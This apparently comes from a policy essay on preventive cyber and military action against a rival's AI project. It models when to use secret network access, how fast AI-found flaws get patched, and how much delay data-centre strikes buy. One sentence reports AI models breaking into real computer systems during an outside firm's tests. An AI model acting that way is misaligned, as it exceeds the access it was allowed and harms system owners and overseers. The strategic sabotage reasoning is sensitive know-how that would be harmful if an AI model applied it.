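Suppose that Blue's cabinet decides in February to hold off and open talks with Red. The talks show Red that Blue takes the project seriously, which prompts Red's company to secure its networks. The company has an AI system that is good at finding software flaws, so it sets thousands of copies to search the networks, and its engineers fix the flaws they find. Blue loses its access in March rather than May, before the diplomats have agreed on an agenda, so delay alone has closed the window.

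Red could hardly promise not to patch its networks until the talks ended. Criminals and other states could exploit the same vulnerabilities, and Blue couldn't verify that Red was keeping the promise without revealing which vulnerabilities it was watching. MAIM's limits on hardening would not help either, because software patches aren't visible from outside.

This fear is justified only if Red's AI finds the weaknesses that Blue relies on, Red's engineers fix them before the talks end, and Blue finds no new ones in the meantime. There is now a lot of evidence about how fast AI finds flaws, less about how fast people fix them, and very little about whether a determined attacker could find new flaws as fast as the defender fixes old ones.

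### When to use a secret way in

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyzes when an attacker should use a secret way into a rival's computers. Using it now may reveal it, but if the attacker saves it for a more important occasion, the rival may find and fix the weakness first.

Two probabilities describe the way in. Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone. The attacker knows what is at stake today, but knows only how likely different stakes are in future years. Its best policy is to choose a threshold and act whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they reach it in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The way in is then worth

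V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first term covers the years in which the attacker acts, gains G and keeps the way in with probability S. The second covers the years in which it waits. Solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

and the attacker chooses the threshold that makes V largest.

Suppose the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and using the way in always exposes it, so S is 0. If P is 0.9, the attacker does best by waiting for a 4 or more, which is worth 2.5/0.595 = 4.20. Acting on any roll is worth 3.50, and waiting for a 5 or more is worth 3.99. If P is 0.3, waiting for a 4 or more is worth only 2.89, and the attacker should act at once whatever the roll. That is still worth 3.50, only slightly better than the 3.49 from waiting for a 2 or more.

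Comparing today's stakes with wPV, the value of keeping the way in until next year, gives the same answers more quickly.

| Persistence over a year | Value of keeping the way in | Lowest roll worth acting on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.40 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1 |

A rival's repairs lower persistence. Even a modest chance of discovery could account for a fall from 0.9 to 0.3, since if the rival has a one in ten chance of finding the weakness each month, persistence over a year is 0.28.

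Repairs can change the attacker's decision on middling rolls, which a patient attacker would have let pass, but not on a 6, when it would attack anyway. Blue's cabinet faces a middling case in February, when it thinks there is a 30% chance that Red's project is real. Fear of losing its access could lead it to attack despite its doubts.

In this example even a roll of 1 brings a small gain, which makes the case for acting look stronger than it is. Axelrod and Iliev say that an attacker should also count losses, such as the harm from breaking an international norm. If reprisals would outweigh the gain when the stakes are low, Blue should let its access lapse unused, however fast Red is repairing its networks.

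The model also treats each year's stakes as independent of the last year's, though Axelrod and Iliev accept that over very short periods it would be better to let stakes depend on earlier ones. Blue's stakes in June depend heavily on what it learns about the project by then. Blue's main reason to wait is that it expects evidence on a known date, which the model doesn't account for.

Waiting is more valuable when a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker with a persistence of 0.3 should no longer act on every roll, but wait for a 4 or higher. A rival's approach to superintelligence would be one of the rare events worth waiting for, so a state that expected it would be foolish to use its best access on something minor.

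High stealth has the opposite effect. When persistence is 0.8, the best policy is to wait for a 3 if stealth is 0.1, but to act on any roll if stealth is 0.7. It is therefore tempting to interfere early in a rivalry, when the evidence against the rival is thinnest, if engineers would mistake the interference for ordinary failures, as Iran's engineers did with Stuxnet.

An attacker may also have several ways in. If Blue had five, each with a 30% chance of lasting a year, and those chances were independent, Blue would have an 83% chance of keeping at least one for the year. They probably would not be independent, because a single decision by Red's company to disconnect its training computers from the internet could close all five at once.

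Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four historical cases and find that the timing made sense in three. The exception is China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China supplied 97% of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then paid for production elsewhere, so China lost leverage that would probably have lasted for years. A state that supplies a rival's AI industry with an essential machine is in a similar position. It would keep its leverage even if the rival repaired its software, but could lose it by using it too early.

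The model's fit with the other three cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody could measure what was at stake for Iran when it attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, so Axelrod and Iliev presume from the haste of the attack that Iran's leaders thought the stakes were high. If the stakes are inferred from the timing, almost any timing fits the model. The model is more useful for working out how repairs should affect a decision than for predicting what governments do.

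### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Before AI was used to find software flaws, a flaw could stay secret for a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on Chrome and Firefox in which other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws over three years. That implies a persistence close to 1. They predicted that persistence would fall as people searched harder for flaws, and that states would then use their access sooner.

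The effort has since grown much larger. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic and about 50 partners began using its AI model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. By comparison, researchers found just over 400 serious problems in Firefox in the three years to 2012. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

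Fixing them is much slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, the freely available code on which much of the internet runs. The count on 2 November looked like this:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
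| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by those people | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that went to maintainers without an outside check. Only 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. In May, 14% of the serious flaws reported had one, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, not counting those still unpatched.

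A patch also has to reach the computers that need it. Anthropic notes that its count doesn't show whether users have installed the patches. In older research that Axelrod and Iliev cite, about 30% of publicly known flaws still had no patch after a month.

Outsiders are less impressed than Anthropic's partners. The security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was withholding details and that almost nothing had been patched. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other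 models. If he is right about that, Blue's agency may not need the world's best model to find new ways in.

Anthropic has begun to respond to the backlog. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it promises to shift its help from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the repairs installed. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, maintainers have had a 90-day deadline. This will change for flaws reported from January 2027, with a 30-day deadline for serious ones.

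These repairs could ruin Blue's plans even if Red's company did nothing unusual. The flaws on Anthropic's list include some in Linux, OpenSSL and nginx, which data centres use worldwide. If Blue's access depended on one of these flaws, a volunteer in a third country might end it with a routine update, or Blue's own companies might fix the flaw to protect themselves.

### How quickly one developer hardened its own systems

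Red's company could probably repair its own software faster than open-source projects repair theirs. Volunteers maintain much of that open-source software in their spare time, and they have to take a stranger's report on trust or check it themselves. A company that finds a hole in its own network can order someone to fix it the same day. Businesses using Anthropic's tool for scanning their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace mainly to businesses fixing their own code.

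The best evidence on how long a whole AI company needs to improve its security comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In early April 2026, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was now worth stealing. Anthropic began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to help, and the product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to normal work, and most had done so by early summer, two to three months after the effort began.

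Much of the work concerned access and configuration rather than finding individual bugs. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held model weights, blocked all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters that was not explicitly allowed, required internal services to authenticate to each other, and retired old configurations. Such changes can stop an intruder even if nobody has discovered the method they are using. By late November the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and set up restricted clusters for sensitive models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

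Anthropic's spring security campaign also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. In July the company discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems during an outside firm's tests, because someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. The company's own security did not cause this, but AI developers' own systems were also breached in 2026, so a large security budget does not guarantee protection. Blue would look for gaps like these, at a contractor or in a system that the security team had forgotten.

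It is also hard to tell how good the improved defences were. The teams met the company's own criteria, and foreign intelligence services have released no data on how well the defences resist them. The improvements might have made the company's networks much harder for a criminal to enter in July than in March, but made little difference to a state agency with years of preparation.

The best-known government tests of AI models' hacking skills, including the British and American test of Kimi K3, measure attack rather than defense. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests. Such results suggest that a model could be very good at finding weaknesses in Red's networks, but they don't show how well it would do against an intruder who was trying to hide from it.

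### What a company cannot repair quickly

Some of the access that Blue has built up over two years may no longer depend on a software flaw. An intruder who got in through a flaw in 2024 could since have copied passwords, created accounts that look legitimate and hidden programs on several machines. Fixing the original flaw would leave all of these in place. Red's company would have to find the intruder and remove every foothold at the same time, because the intruder could use any that remained to come back.

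An employee who works for Blue is even harder to remove with software. Axelrod and Iliev include insiders and deception among the ways to exploit a weakness, alone or combined with technical methods. Red's company can limit each employee's access and use AI to watch for odd behaviour, but somebody has to be able to change the training software. If Red began to suspect its own staff in the middle of a race, that would also slow the project.

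Old software and equipment limit how fast a company can secure its network. Some systems are so old that no one dares to change them, so the company may have to replace them. In February an AI system might find the weakness in the old network equipment that gives Blue its access, but it can't make a supplier deliver thousands of new devices in a week. If the fault is in a chip's design, the company may have to work around it for years.

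Repairs can also interrupt the work they are meant to protect. Engineers would have to restart some computers and disconnect others in the middle of a training run. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents. A similar pause at Red's company would partly ease Blue's problem, because the project would not advance while its security improved. Red's managers would have to choose between protecting the training run and finishing it on time.

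New software creates new weaknesses too. AI companies connect their models to other programs through tools that are often only a year or two old. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that researchers found dozens of flaws in software built on one common standard for these connections, and that many were still unfixed in late November. A company automating its own research would add such connections every week.

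Finally, Blue's agency could use AI too. Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Each published patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and AI shortens the time an attacker needs to exploit that flaw on computers that haven't been patched. During the weeks when Red's engineers were installing patches, Blue might find new ways into Red's networks while losing others.

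### A defender with the better model

Red's company would still have some large advantages. It has the source code of its own programs and can search them directly, while Blue has to probe from outside without being noticed. It has a single management, enough money and no volunteers to persuade. It needs to secure only the routes to the training cluster and the weights, not every computer it owns. Its best model may also be one that nobody else has.

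A better AI helps a defender more if attackers tend to find the same flaws that it does. Suppose Red's network has 100 serious flaws, and Red's AI finds and closes 90 of them. Blue's much weaker AI would have found only half of the original 100. If Blue's AI can find only flaws that Red's AI also finds, it now finds none. But if the two systems search in unrelated ways, Blue's AI will find about five of the remaining ten, and its chance of finding none is about one in a thousand.

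There is little evidence on whether a rival's AI could secure its own networks during a standoff. Among human searchers, the old rediscovery rate for browser flaws was only 3–5%. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's 37,966 findings, or 4.4%, although a duplicate may mean that a model reported the same flaw twice. Both figures suggest that flaws are so plentiful that two searchers often find different ones. The overlap between AI systems could be much larger if similar training gives them similar blind spots.

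A defender can avoid this problem by having less to defend. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes a review aimed at shrinking the attack surface of 25 open-source projects, meaning the parts of a program that outsiders can reach. The security researcher Halvar Flake called shrinking the attack surface "the one thing that reliably works". Removing an unused feature also removes any undiscovered flaws in it. Red's company could greatly reduce its attack surface, because a training cluster doesn't need to serve the public.

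Red's company might also find Blue's way into its network and leave it open. Axelrod and Iliev compare timing a cyberattack to timing a double agent's big lie, since the other side may discover the agent before the lie is told. Red could watch what Blue did with its access and feed it false reports about the project. Blue's cabinet would then be wrong about both the state of Red's AI and Blue's ability to stop it, and might wait until June for evidence that Red had fabricated.

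### How many months of talks Blue can afford

This evidence suggests that a leading AI company that expected an attack could cut off the easiest routes into its networks within a few weeks. In two to three months, it could plausibly close most of the software weaknesses an outsider would use. Dealing with old equipment, suppliers, insiders and intruders already inside would probably take six months or more, and the company could never be sure it had finished. The estimate of two to three months depends heavily on Anthropic's account of its own work. A much better model would speed up the search for flaws more than it would speed up deliveries, restarts and the removal of hidden intruders.

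Blue's cabinet can compare these estimates with the table, which gives the fastest monthly fall in a strike's chance of success at which Blue still does better to wait. The table uses the earlier figures of a loss of 100 if Red succeeds, a loss of 20 from a strike, and an 80% chance that a strike now would work. It covers a case in which Red has no plans to replace its equipment, so the chance of success falls only because of repairs, by the same proportion each month. In this case, the evidence also settles the question when it arrives.

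| Chance that the project is real | Evidence due in one month | In two months | In four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 35% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| 80% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

If hardening halved Blue's chance of success every two to three months, that chance would fall by 21% to 29% a month. A cabinet with a 30% belief could then justify two months of talks, but not quite four. At 50%, even one month would be borderline, and at 80% Blue should not wait. The halving time is a guess based on how long Anthropic's campaign took, and Blue's agency would know more about its own access than any outsider. But when the evidence is weak, the fear of hardening is clearly a poor reason to refuse a few weeks of talks, though it is a better reason to ask for short talks or to look for ways to get the June evidence in April.

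Blue would have to measure the decline carefully. If its agency lost one of its ways into Red's networks during the first week of talks, the cabinet might conclude that Red was using the negotiations as cover, when the cause might equally be an update that Red's company had scheduled months before. Red could not judge its safety by how few intrusions it had noticed. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders that an attacker with good access may be saving it for a day when more is at stake.

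### If only missiles are left

Better network security might not make Red's project safer overall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that strong cyber defence would leave missile attack as the only threat. They think carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative to a race, and they count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing. A missile-only deterrent is harder to use in a limited way, so Hendrycks and Khoja's plan for gradual escalation would lose its less severe steps.

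In the earlier example, Blue could let its cyber access lapse because it could still bomb the data centres, at a loss of 50. If bombing would lose Blue more than about 67, as it easily could against a nuclear-armed Red, Blue would do better on these figures to use its cyber access in February, while its cabinet still thought the project was probably harmless. Effective hardening is therefore most dangerous between nuclear powers, because a state about to lose its cyber access is least able to fall back on bombing.

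Red might offer to stop training while the talks lasted. The repairs would continue, but its AI would also take longer to become dangerous, so Blue would lose less by waiting. However, Red would leave the talks with better defences than it had at the start, and if it then resumed training, Blue would have to choose between accepting that and sending bombers.

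## Attacks on data centres and the point after which sabotage fails

Before sending bombers, Blue's cabinet would want to know how quickly a company recovers from losing its data centres. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and Ukrainian drones hit those of Yandex, often described as Russia's Google, that October. Neither campaign looks like an attempt to stop an AI breakthrough, but the damage and repairs give some idea of what bombing an AI project would achieve.

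### What the drones hit and how fast services came back

On the night of 7 October, Ukrainian drones started a fire at one of Yandex's six data centres, in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and the company shut the site down. A strike on 9 October disabled part of a second site, in Kaluga, and on 11 October a third, in Vladimir, went offline completely. Sasovo reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its AI models (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). Ukraine then widened the campaign to target a data centre belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte (Euronews, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*, 2026).

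Yandex moved work from Sasovo to its other sites on the first day, but monitors cited in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that its network connectivity still fell to about 70% of normal. Each further strike left the company with less spare capacity to move work to. *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (Meduza, 2026) reports that customers could not access their money, a glucose-monitoring service used by diabetics had trouble, and people in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis.

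Yandex's search, maps, taxi and mail services were already returning on 11 October, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026), though payments took longer. On 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported that the key functions of every Yandex service were working again. Engineers were still restoring the remaining features, the Moskva news agency reported. By 2 December, users could access 99.99% of their Yandex Disk files, according to Vedomosti.

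Replacing the damaged equipment will take longer, and experts cited in Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) expected it to take about six months. Yandex recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and gave up on recovering the rest, which may come to 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The strikes cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, and the water caused further damage. Most customers resumed work in other regions using backups or copies of data they could still reach. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not recover customer data at two of the sites if there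 were no copies elsewhere.

So services came back within weeks and copied data survived, while the machines needed months. The machines matter most for an AI project, and early estimates of the damage to Yandex's machines were probably wrong. A week after the first strike, computing specialists thought fire and smoke had seriously damaged all three supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reported that cleaning the machines could take months and replacing their chips could take years. The Council on Foreign Relations also expected a setback, because Russia cannot easily buy more of the American-designed chips that the supercomputers use.

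On 26 October Yandex announced that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them out. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that they were not yet running again, so the strikes had interrupted training for at least 18 days. Yandex has a motive to play down its losses, and the outside specialists were guessing from photographs of smoke and their knowledge of the cooling system. An attacker deciding whether to strike again would have had to choose between Yandex's claim that the machines were unharmed and the specialists' estimate of a delay lasting years.

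### Why these attacks were not preventive

Kyiv called the October strikes a response to recent Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, places them in a longer campaign against infrastructure that Russia's biggest businesses depend on, and says the campaign had not included data centres before. President Volodymyr Zelensky cited a drop in abuse from automated accounts on social media as a benefit, but others soon disputed that claim.

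Russia was also not close to an AI breakthrough that the strikes could have prevented. A university close to the Kremlin puts the country as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have almost no effect on the global race. The campaign plainly disrupted Russian life and business, but if Ukraine had wanted to slow Russian AI, it would have counted the removal of three undamaged supercomputers as a failure.

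The Gulf strikes hit commercial cloud services in the early days of a war. Iran did not attack a frontier AI project, but it threatened Stargate UAE, a planned ten-square-mile AI campus that is now reportedly under review. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and their undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. Such threats can slow the construction of computing capacity even without an attack, because insurers and investors respond to them.

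Both cases are weak evidence about whether a government would start a war over AI, because the wars had already started. But Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, bombed data centres in nuclear-armed Russia for weeks, so nuclear weapons evidently do not protect a data centre once a conventional war is under way. The outages are also relevant to the consequences an attacker would face. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would spare civilians. Distance would protect people from the explosions, but it would not have helped the diabetics, because two of the Yandex sites ran everyday services and AI training in the same facility.

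### How an attack stops being useful

Sabotage becomes futile most abruptly when Red finishes training its model. The day before training ends, a strike on the right building may delay Red by weeks. A day later, Red's engineers can have copies of the finished weights in a dozen places, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. If Blue destroyed 60% of the chips running them, 4,000 copies would keep working.

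Checkpoints can protect a project earlier if the company stores them in another city. A strike then destroys only the training progress made since the last copy was sent. Red could arrange this in an afternoon by changing where its software saves files, and Blue might never notice. The losses at Yandex and Amazon fell on customers who had kept their data in one place, which a company spending billions on a training run is unlikely to do. Surviving checkpoints don't close the window, but they limit a strike to delaying the run, since the company still needs chips to finish it.

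Computing usually spreads over more sites gradually, because companies take years to plan and build them, but the last step of moving the machines can be quick. The Council on Foreign Relations stresses that data centres can't move when threatened. This is true of the buildings, but Yandex removed three supercomputers from theirs in less than three weeks. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) adds that the machines do not depend on one another, so the company can put each in a different place.

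Ideas also tend to leak slowly, as researchers publish, gossip and change jobs, though a single theft or careless publication can reveal a whole method overnight. Once several companies in Red know how to build the system, bombing one of them mostly puts the next one in the lead. By then Blue may have learned the method too, which would give it less to fear and less reason to strike.

Hardened buildings take longest. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. If a company needs 18 months for an ordinary site, it would need four and a half to seven and a half years for a buried one. The window for attacking any particular machine closes suddenly, on the day it moves underground, but Blue would have years of warning.

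The remaining cause makes the attack too dangerous, though no less effective. Red's AI may give Red new ways to retaliate, such as disabling Blue's power grid. This ability would probably grow with each new model, but Blue might discover it all at once if Red chose to demonstrate it. Red could not deter Blue with an ability it kept secret, but demonstrating it would show Blue that the project it feared was real.

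An attacker can therefore place the point of futility too early or too late. Blue would probably see new buildings going up and might panic, even though construction closes the window slowly. It would probably not see engineers copying a file, which can close the window in an hour.

### How much delay a strike buys

A simple calculation shows why the last months before completion are so different from the earlier ones. All its figures are illustrative. Suppose a strike removes a share f of a project's computing for r months, at a time when m months of work at the full rate remain, and that the checkpoints survive. The project continues at the reduced rate of 1 − f. If it is still unfinished when the computing returns, it has lost f·r months of work. If it finishes before then, the remaining work takes m/(1 − f) months instead of m, so the delay is m·f/(1 − f). The actual delay is whichever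 is smaller:

delay = min( f·r , m·f/(1 − f) )

If the strike removes 60% of the computing power for ten months, it can delay the project by at most 0.6 × 10 = 6 months. If two months of work are left, the delay is 2 × 0.6/0.4 = 3 months. The table applies the same figures to Red's project, which Blue expects to become dangerous in October.

| Date of the strike | Full-rate work remaining | Delay |
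|---|---|---|
| February | 8 months | 6 months |
| June | 4 months | 6 months |
| August | 2 months | 3 months |
| September | 1 month | 1.5 months |
| Last week of September | 1 week | about 10 days |

A raid in June would delay the project by as much as one in February. The delay from bombing starts to shrink only when r(1 − f) months of work remain, which is four months here, and each further month of waiting then shortens it by a month and a half. Blue's cyber access ends earlier, in May. If the cabinet is willing to bomb at all, it loses nothing by waiting for the June report, provided that Red will finish in October as expected. If Red is really two months further along than Blue thinks, a June raid delays the project by three months instead of six.

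The formula also gives the last useful date for a strike. If Blue needs a delay of at least D months, it must strike while at least D(1 − f)/f months of work remain. For a three-month delay, it must strike at least two months before completion. If it needs a delay of more than six months, no strike date is early enough.

Several of the assumptions favour the attacker. The calculation assumes that the lost computing capacity stays out of use for the full ten months and then returns all at once, whereas a company would normally repair its sites gradually. If capacity returned steadily over the ten months, the longest possible delay would be three months rather than six, and a strike with two months of work remaining would delay the project by a little under two months.

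A company can also shift its remaining chips to the work it cares about most. Suppose Red's company uses 30% of its computing for the dangerous project and the rest to serve customers, and Blue destroys 60% of the total. The company could cut off its customers and continue the project without delay, because the remaining 40% is more than the project needs. If the project had been using 80% of the total, it would fall to half speed. In practice the switch would be harder, because chips that serve customers may lack the fast connections that training needs. But the strike's effect depends on the share of computing the project loses after the company reassigns its chips, and an outside observer would tend to overestimate that share.

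Destroying the checkpoints as well would greatly increase the delay. If Red had two months of work left and lost 60% of its computing along with the previous three months of progress, it would have five months of work to do at the reduced rate. The delay would rise from three months to ten and a half. This gives Blue a reason to want cyber access and bombers available at the same time, and Red a reason to keep an offline copy of its checkpoints.

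The Yandex case gives a rough check on these numbers. If its six data centres had been equal in size, and three had been out of action for the six months that experts expected, an AI project spread evenly over them would have lost at most 0.5 × 6 = 3 months. An attacker could cause more delay by striking again whenever the company made repairs, but that would mean fighting a sustained war. With 60% of capacity lost, each additional month of bombing would add 0.6 months of delay, as long as the project had enough work left.

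### Delay compared with the attacker's own lag

The value of a six-month delay depends on how the attacker uses it. A state that strikes because it is behind wants to catch up, or at least to avoid facing a rival's finished system without one of its own. If it trails by eight months, roughly the gap between China and the United States, a six-month delay leaves it two months behind. If repairs took ten months, it would have to remove 80% of the leader's computing to draw level. If they took six months, as at Yandex, it could not draw level even by destroying all of the leader's computing, unless it also destroyed the checkpoints.

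Larger AI companies might need longer than Yandex to rebuild, because they would have to replace far more chips from a supply chain that is already stretched. But the laggard's progress would probably suffer too, since a country whose AI industry had just lost half its computing would have strong reason to retaliate. Russia and Ukraine have already exchanged attacks on data centres. If a war deprives both sides of the same share of their computing for the same time, and both still have plenty of work left, the laggard will still be eight months behind.

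A state that is eight months ahead and delays its rival by six months extends its lead to 14 months, if the rival does not retaliate. When a laggard delays the leader, the first several months only shrink its deficit. This difference is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's finding that the state with AGI has the stronger motive to attack, and it suggests why they may be right even when the leader has less at stake.

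A laggard could improve its position by stealing its rival's latest checkpoint before bombing the rival's data centres. After the attack, it would have the same unfinished model as its rival and more chips to finish it with. Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of weights near the bottom of their ladder of escalation, well below the bombing of data centres, but for a state that is behind, the two make most sense together. Doing both would alarm the victim more than either act alone, because it would look more like an attempt to reach superintelligence first than an attempt to stop it.

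Even a delay too short to close the gap can be useful. Three months might be enough to finish hardening a power grid against AI-designed attacks, though probably not to negotiate and verify a treaty.

### Outrunning the strike

Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a determined state can escape the threat of sabotage by reaching superintelligence before its rival attacks and using it to block the attack. The threat would then encourage the rush to superintelligence that it was meant to prevent, because a government that expected sabotage as it came close to finishing would want to finish as quickly and secretly as it could.

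To escape an attack, a state must finish the system and turn it into protection before the missiles arrive. In an earlier example, Blue needed two months to notice a recursion in Red and another month to decide and act. If Red's recursion takes three weeks, Red has a little over two months left to protect itself. That might be enough time for protection that relies on software. A superintelligence could fix the security holes in Red's networks, or find enough holes in Blue's that Blue's generals no longer trusted their own communications. It would not be enough time for missile defences, which need factories, tests and crews.

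Elsewhere in the same essay, Mazarr gives the best reason to doubt a quick escape. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, and thinks many of its advantages will take years to become tangible because people have to validate the discoveries and manufacture the products. During those years, a rival could still bomb the data centres that house the leading state's very capable AI. The two claims are consistent only if he means the escape argument as an answer to people who expect a sudden leap. On that reading, MAIM faces a dilemma, because the racer may escape if the leap is sudden, and no particular moment justifies a war if progress is gradual.

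MAIM's defenders reply that the racer can't hide or protect what it is building. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Burying them takes years, during which a rival could sabotage the construction, and a finished site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They add that expanding a buried supercomputer tenfold would be prohibitively difficult, so a project that outgrew its bunker would have to return to the surface. A rival could also threaten something outside the AI industry.

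This is a good answer to whether the attacker can hit the buildings, but it does less to show that hitting them would stop the project. Once the weights exist, bombing reduces the number of copies that can run, and a state with 4,000 tireless AI researchers may still find a way to protect itself. The reply is strongest if the attacker acts during the recursion, months before the end, when the evidence is likely to be poor.

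### How concentrated the computing is

Mazarr also doubts that an attacker could strike enough of a rival's computing capacity. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, neither country could carry out MAIM's most severe conventional threat.

His essay counts the targets, though, and not how much of the computing each one holds. Suppose Red's company has 20 sites, of which two have 30% of its chips each and the other 18 share the remaining 40%. Blue can destroy 60% of the chips by hitting two sites, but would have to hit 12 if the chips were spread evenly. A list of hundreds of places across a country may therefore overstate the difficulty for an attacker that wants to delay a single project. It is accurate for an attacker that wants to cripple the country's entire AI industry,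 as a government might need to do if it could not tell which company was conducting the dangerous research.

Yandex was concentrated in this way. Two thirds of its supercomputers, by number, were reportedly at one site, which the first strike of the campaign shut down. Three strikes over four days put half of its data centres wholly or partly out of action, and Ukraine used drones, not hypersonic missiles. But Ukraine borders Russia, while an ocean separates the United States from China. Yandex also ended the concentration once it had a reason to, so a second wave of attacks on the site at the end of October would have missed the supercomputers.

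Data centres are getting larger, which favours MAIM because large sites are easy to find. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an average data centre has historically covered about 100,000 square feet, and those that train the most advanced AI can be much larger. But a campus of several square miles is harder to destroy than it may seem, because bombs that wreck two halls may leave 20 others intact. The attacker would do better to hit something the halls share, such as their power supply, but that damage would be easier to repair.

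The trend in training methods may support Mazarr's view. Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 on chips in several data centres at once, so a company does not need to keep a large training run in one data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may one day need less centralisation or fewer chips, and suggest that AI-assisted inspections could help then, but they expect this only in the "far future". If it happens sooner, large data centres will still be exposed to attack but will matter less to AI development.

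On this evidence, a strike could plausibly delay one company's project by several months as long as a few sites hold most of its chips. Conventional bombing seems much less likely to delay a large country's development of advanced AI by years.

### Riding out an attack

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed an "AGI Rideout" strategy, under which America would make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. It would also develop counters to new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race goes, and to leave American leaders as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI. Frelinger and Mueller insist that it is not a plan to win the race or to slow it down.

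In the earlier invented figures, Blue loses 100 if Red's project succeeds and 50 if it bombs Red. If bombing has an 80% chance of stopping the project, it is better than doing nothing once the cabinet is more than 62.5% sure that the project is real. If resilience cuts that chance to 40%, bombing is never worthwhile, because even if the cabinet were certain, Blue would lose 50 to reduce its expected loss from Red's project by 40.

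The plan's other half, countering a rival's new weapons, makes the state that adopts it less eager to strike. If Blue could limit the harm from Red's success to 60 instead of 100, bombing with an 80% chance of success would avoid an expected loss of at most 48 but cause Blue a loss of 50. Blue could then sensibly let its window close. This is perhaps the strategy's most attractive feature, since it reduces a government's incentive to strike without requiring it to trust anyone.

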